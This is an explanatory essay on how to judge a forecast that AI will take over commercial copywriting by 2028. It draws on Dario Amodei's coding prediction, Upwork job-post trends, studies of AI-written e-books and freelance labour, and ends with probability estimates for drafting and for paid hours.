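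Dostert's goal was achievable, but useful systems came decades later and learned from large collections of translated text instead of following hand-written rules. Even in 2023, Alexander's table did not list translating as well as a fluent amateur among the milestones AI had reached.

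## Judging a claim that writing work is about to be automated

Someone might claim at the end of 2026 that AI will do most commercial copywriting within two years. The errors in past forecasts suggest five ways to check such a claim: restating it so that it can be proven wrong, finding a measure with comparable readings, projecting the trend as a range, asking experts for their reasons as well as their dates, and forecasting adoption separately from ability. Adoption needs the most evidence, because businesses may keep paying people to write copy for years after a model can write it well.

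### Step 1: restate the claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim about programming in March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all the code. Fortune (2025) wrote that this could eliminate thousands of software jobs, although Amodei had said that programmers would still have to decide on the design.

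Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered, or which code counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably applies the forecast to Anthropic alone and checks it a little over seven months after he made it. It estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those that ran only once, would bring the AI-written share across the company closer to 90%. Amodei told an interviewer that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to many teams there.

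Merged code is the fairer test because it is closer to what people mean by the code an engineer writes. By that test, the forecast of 90% by September 2025 was wrong. Redwood Research expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months, but someone who runs a coding tool is not a typical programmer. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, which doesn't establish that the share had reached 90%.

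Redwood Research reads the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success by the six-month mark. That gives a squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The twelve-month part can't be scored, because "may" gives no probability. When the twelve months were up, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged the forecast leniently because AI might well have generated 90% of all the lines of code written that day.

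None of these percentages measures how much work AI automated. If programmers still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code but replaces none of their work. METR (2026) raises this possibility about Anthropic's own output. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code for the same function, and much of it may be low-stakes code worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. Amodei said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers" (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*).

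The copywriting claim has the same ambiguity, so it needs two versions. In both, the task is writing product descriptions, advertisements, sales emails, web pages and company blog posts, and the text is good enough if a business publishes it under its own name at its usual standard.

- **Drafting:** by 31 December 2028, AI writes the first full draft of more than half of new commercial copy.
- **Work:** in the second half of 2028, people's paid hours on commercial copywriting, including prompting, checking and editing, are less than half of what they were in the second half of 2026.

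Without this step, a believer and a sceptic can both say in 2028 that the same events proved them right. Small differences in wording matter too. In a survey of 1,229 authors by the book-marketing company BookBub, 45% used AI to assist with their work, but only about a third used it for plotting, outlining or writing. The task also has to be narrow, because the risk of automation can vary widely within one job. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which covers freelancers in Kenya, rates writing as a whole at low risk but finds that proofreading and research are much more exposed than writing that depends on context and dealing with people.

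### Step 2: find a measure with comparable readings

Exposure scores estimate how much of a job generative AI could affect, not how much of it employers have handed over. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives poets, lyricists and creative writers the highest score of any occupation, 0.84. Writers and authors, at 0.78, and editors, at 0.72, are also among the highest. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) ranks occupations by the share of jobs connected with generative AI, and its figures are far lower: 5.8% for writers and authors, 3% for interpreters and translators, and 1.9% for editors. Each paper's table gives only one figure per occupation, so neither shows how fast anything is changing.

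Blind tests of quality also help little in judging such a claim. General readers already preferred ChatGPT-4's advertising copy to human experts' in 2023, so forecasters have no threshold left to predict on that measure.

The best data series for judging the work version of the claim comes from Upwork, an online marketplace where businesses hire freelancers. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report that content writing made up 1.27% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2026, down 0.57 percentage points from a year earlier. That is a 31% fall, from 1.84%. Both figures cover the same months of the year, so seasonal demand can't explain the fall.

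A third, rougher estimate of content writing's share of Upwork posts in early 2023 is nearly 5%. It is inferred from two figures: Chin and colleagues say that content writing's share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its Upwork share in early 2023, and content writing averaged 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026.

The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. A more serious limitation is that the series covers only freelance jobs on one site, and short freelance jobs may be the first that businesses hand to a chatbot.

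For the claim that AI will do the drafting, the closest thing to a trend comes from books. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran one detector on samples of new Amazon e-books. The share in which it detected AI text rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. E-books are not copywriting, but they show how quickly people adopt AI drafting when nobody restricts it.

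A measure of automation is poorly chosen if it can improve while people still have as much work to do. For example, anyone who tracked lines of code would have reported enormous progress at a company that needed as many engineers as before.

### Step 3: extend the trend, with a range

A straight line through the last two Upwork readings reaches zero in the middle of 2028, when no client on the site would want a content writer at all. A constant percentage fall is more plausible. If the share falls by a fraction d each year, the part left after two years is

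(1 − d)²

The share fell by about 38% a year from early 2023 to early 2025, based on the rough first reading, and by 31% in the year after that. If it keeps falling by 31% a year, 48% of the current share will be left after two years. If the rate returns to 38% a year, 38% will be left, and if it slows by another 7 percentage points, to 24% a year, 58% will be left.

The e-book share has been rising by about 15 percentage points a year, and a straight line would pass 100% in 2028. An S-curve fitted to the same data, with the odds multiplying by nearly 1.9 each year, puts the share at about 91% at the end of 2028.

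The range keeps a forecaster from treating one fitted line as a fact, and it can be checked early. If the three rates are sensible, content writing's share of Upwork posts should be between 0.79% and 0.97% in the first half of 2027. A share outside those limits would mean that the trend had changed or the range was too narrow.

### Step 4: ask experts for reasons, and correct their dates

Machine-learning researchers have tended to predict that AI would gain writing abilities later than it did. The 2016 panel was about three years late on average for five written-language tasks, and the 2022 panel did worse. If such a panel now predicted that AI would write publishable copy without human editing in 2030, a careful judge would also take 2027 seriously. Forecasts by laboratory leaders may need the opposite correction. Amodei's forecast implied a wait of about four and a half months, and Redwood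 Research's estimate of the true wait is two to three times as long. By that ratio, a leader's "two years" could mean four or more, although one scored claim is weak evidence for any correction.

The correction to the researchers' dates applies only to forecasts of ability. The surveys mostly asked when AI could do a task, and never asked when employers would stop paying people to do it. Moving an adoption forecast three years earlier because experts' dates for essay writing were too late would confuse ability with adoption, which Step 1 is meant to prevent.

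An expert's reasons can be more useful than the date they predict, because other people can check the reasons. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper about freelancers, lists AI's inconsistency, its weak grasp of context and the time needed to verify its output as freelancers' main worries about relying on it to learn new skills. All three would also slow down a copywriter. A marketing manager might add legal approval or repeated client revisions, which machine-learning researchers are less likely to think of. If an expert keeps the same date after an obstacle disappears, the prediction wasn't based on that obstacle.

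### Step 5: forecast adoption separately

**Freelance writers after ChatGPT.** Freelance markets show changes early because clients hire for short projects and can stop hiring easily. Brookings points out that official employment statistics may miss these early changes.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) used the job histories of 79,322 Upwork freelancers to compare how work changed after November 2022 for writers, editors and proofreaders with how it changed in less affected occupations. *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu) counted job posts on a large freelancing platform and compared posts for work open to automation with posts for manual-intensive work. The Decoder gives the study's separate figure for writing. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted more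 than three million posts into 116 groups by skill and compared the 12 groups that ChatGPT could substitute for with 45 that it did not affect.

| Study | Months of data after ChatGPT's release | Measure | Change against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | 5 | Monthly jobs per writer | −2% |
| Hui and colleagues | 5 | Monthly earnings per writer | −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | 8 | Posts for writing jobs | −30% |
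| Teutloff and colleagues | 10 | Posts for skills ChatGPT can substitute for | −25% |

A forecaster who knew only the 2% figure or only the 30% figure could be badly misled about the future. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Hui and colleagues counted jobs per freelancer, and only for people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. If half the writing jobs and half the writers disappeared, the remaining writers would have as many jobs as before, on average. Some writers probably did leave. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which the numbers of writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both fell, with jobs falling faster.

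Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for substitutable skills fell by only 7% in absolute terms. The 25% figure is larger because it is relative to posts for unaffected skills, which grew. Economists want the larger figure because it estimates ChatGPT's effect. But the copywriting claim is about total hours, so a forecaster should not treat the whole 25% as lost work.

Losses were greatest for short, routine pieces. Teutloff and colleagues report that work fell by 59% for "About Us" pages and 52% for writing about real estate, against 23% for translation between Western European languages. Jobs lasting up to three weeks fell most. Freelancers with good records were not protected, and Hui and colleagues found some evidence that the top freelancers lost more than others.

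Content writing's share was still falling by almost a third a year in the 2026 Upwork figures, so the decline seems to have been more than a brief shock after ChatGPT came out. Clients also don't seem to be hiring many people just to operate ChatGPT. Chin and colleagues found that, among posts that involved AI, producing AI-generated written content lost share between 2023 and 2025, while producing videos and running marketing campaigns gained. Presumably many clients now ask ChatGPT for the text themselves. Chin and colleagues couldn't match ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so they present this as a pattern, not proof.

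A fall in writing jobs doesn't necessarily mean less work for the people who used to do them. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers on one platform, where total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT's release, although established freelancers made 51–62% fewer bids and many changed the kind of work they did. Outside freelancing, the effect may depend on age. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites payroll data in which employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell sharply for people early in their careers but stayed broadly stable for experienced workers. Neither result is specific to copywriters.

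AI can produce most new writing without people writing any less, as has happened in the book market. Reimers and Waldfogel found that new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before ChatGPT to more than 300,000 in late 2025. AI text appeared in 60% of the late-2025 books, which leaves some 120,000 a month without it, at least as many as before. Authors who were already active before ChatGPT published more after it. The AI-text detector flagged almost no books from 2020 to 2022, so false positives can't explain much of the rise in flagged books.

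Most of the AI books found few readers. They averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for the other books. After adjusting for category, month of publication and the time ratings take to build up, the AI books still had about 61% fewer ratings. Much of this gap exists because authors who use AI tend to get fewer ratings anyway. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the original gap remained.

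Sales data are less reassuring for human authors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched the full text of 14,419 genre novels to daily sales. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of sales in the months around release. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. One of these novels sold 80,431 copies, a commercial success by most standards. However, a novel that is a quarter AI text may still be mostly a person's work.

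Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of books in their sample grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold. The first figure exaggerates the growth in publishing because it is a running total of books published since January 2023, which would have grown 13-fold even if new titles had appeared at a constant rate. More convincingly, they compared books over equal sales periods and found that revenue per novel without AI text fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Human authors can therefore publish as many books as ever and earn less from each. The romance novelist Jess Michaels, who has published 117 novels since 1999, told The Week that her sales had dropped so far that she was considering giving up.

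Romance also shows how few copies an AI book needs to sell to be worthwhile. Coral Hart published more than 200 romance novels in a year. One of her programs wrote a novel in about 45 minutes while she talked to a reporter, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots*. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, puts her total sales at about 50,000 copies, or about 250 per title, which would be far too few for a novel that took six months to write. But publishing many books doesn't guarantee buyers. Krass also mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 books by ChatGPT on sale, some of which have never sold a copy.

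Hart hides her use of AI because readers rate fiction lower when they believe a machine wrote it. That bias mostly doesn't protect copywriters from automation, because a product description carries no author's name and few shoppers care who wrote it.

**From drafts to paid hours.** Automating the draft reduces the hours per piece, but the total also depends on how many pieces businesses order from people:

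paid hours = pieces ordered from people × hours per piece

Reimers and Waldfogel cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which help from a GPT model cut the time for writing tasks by roughly 40%. That would mean 40% fewer writers only if demand for writing stayed the same. If cheaper copy led businesses to order 25% more of it from people, total hours would fall by 25%, since 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

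Checking AI-written text takes up some of the saving from automation. The Week reports that in 2026 the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum had to answer for invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book he had researched with AI. A shop has similar reasons to check what a chatbot writes about the safety of a kettle. Copyright is less of an obstacle. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of the expression, which matters greatly to a publisher of novels but hardly at all to a shop selling kettles.

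A forecaster who skips this step will usually predict the technology correctly but misjudge how much it changes the job. The mistake shows when AI can write drafts as predicted, but businesses still pay for most of the same hours of work.

### The copywriting forecast

The drafting version of the claim has an estimated 75–90% probability of coming true by the end of 2028. AI already writes well enough for much advertising copy, content writing is among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and most new e-books already contain AI text. The estimate is not higher because the evidence does not include a direct measurement of commercial copy.

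The work version needs more assumptions. The freelance figures in the table come from the Upwork trend in Step 3, and the rest are judgements. The table assumes that freelancers do a third of the work, and that staff and agency work falls more slowly than freelance work because employees have other duties and clients have contracts. It also assumes that hours per piece fall by less than the 40% in the experiment, because many writers already use AI in 2026 and the quickest jobs disappear first.

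| Left in late 2028, as a share of late 2026 | Slow change | Middle | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance pieces | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Staff and agency pieces | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| All pieces | 83% | 73% | 63% |
| Hours per piece | 95% | 85% | 75% |
| **Paid hours** | **79%** | **62%** | **47%** |

Paid hours fall below half only if everything changes fast. The chance of that is about 15% if the slow and fast columns mark the ends of an 80% range and the spread is roughly bell-shaped.

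Cautious forecasts of this kind have a bad record. The 2022 panel was cautious about essays and question answering months before ChatGPT. A reader of the 2% result might have expected a gentle decline in freelance writing, but content writing's share of Upwork posts has fallen by roughly three-quarters since early 2023. The staff figures are the weakest part of the table, because AI systems that can take a brief, check facts and handle revisions could cut employees' hours as fast as freelancers'. The assumed split between freelance and staff work matters just as much. If freelancers do two-thirds of the work instead of a third, 51% of paid hours remain in the middle column, and the chance that paid hours fall below half rises to about 45%.

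The opposite complaint is that people who extrapolate trends assume AI will replace writers once it can do their work. Fortune's headline jobs figure had no basis in what Amodei said, and AI reached a 60% share of new e-books without human authors writing less. But the complaint doesn't refute the Upwork trend, which directly measures demand for people. It does show that job posts on one site may be a poor guide to hours worked across the economy, since a company that stops hiring freelancers may give the same work to an employee with a chatbot.

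If the larger freelance share has a one-in-five chance of being right, the estimate rises to about 21% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45%). A single figure would be too precise because so many of the inputs rest on judgement. The probability that AI takes over most commercial copywriting work by the end of 2028 is about 10–30%.
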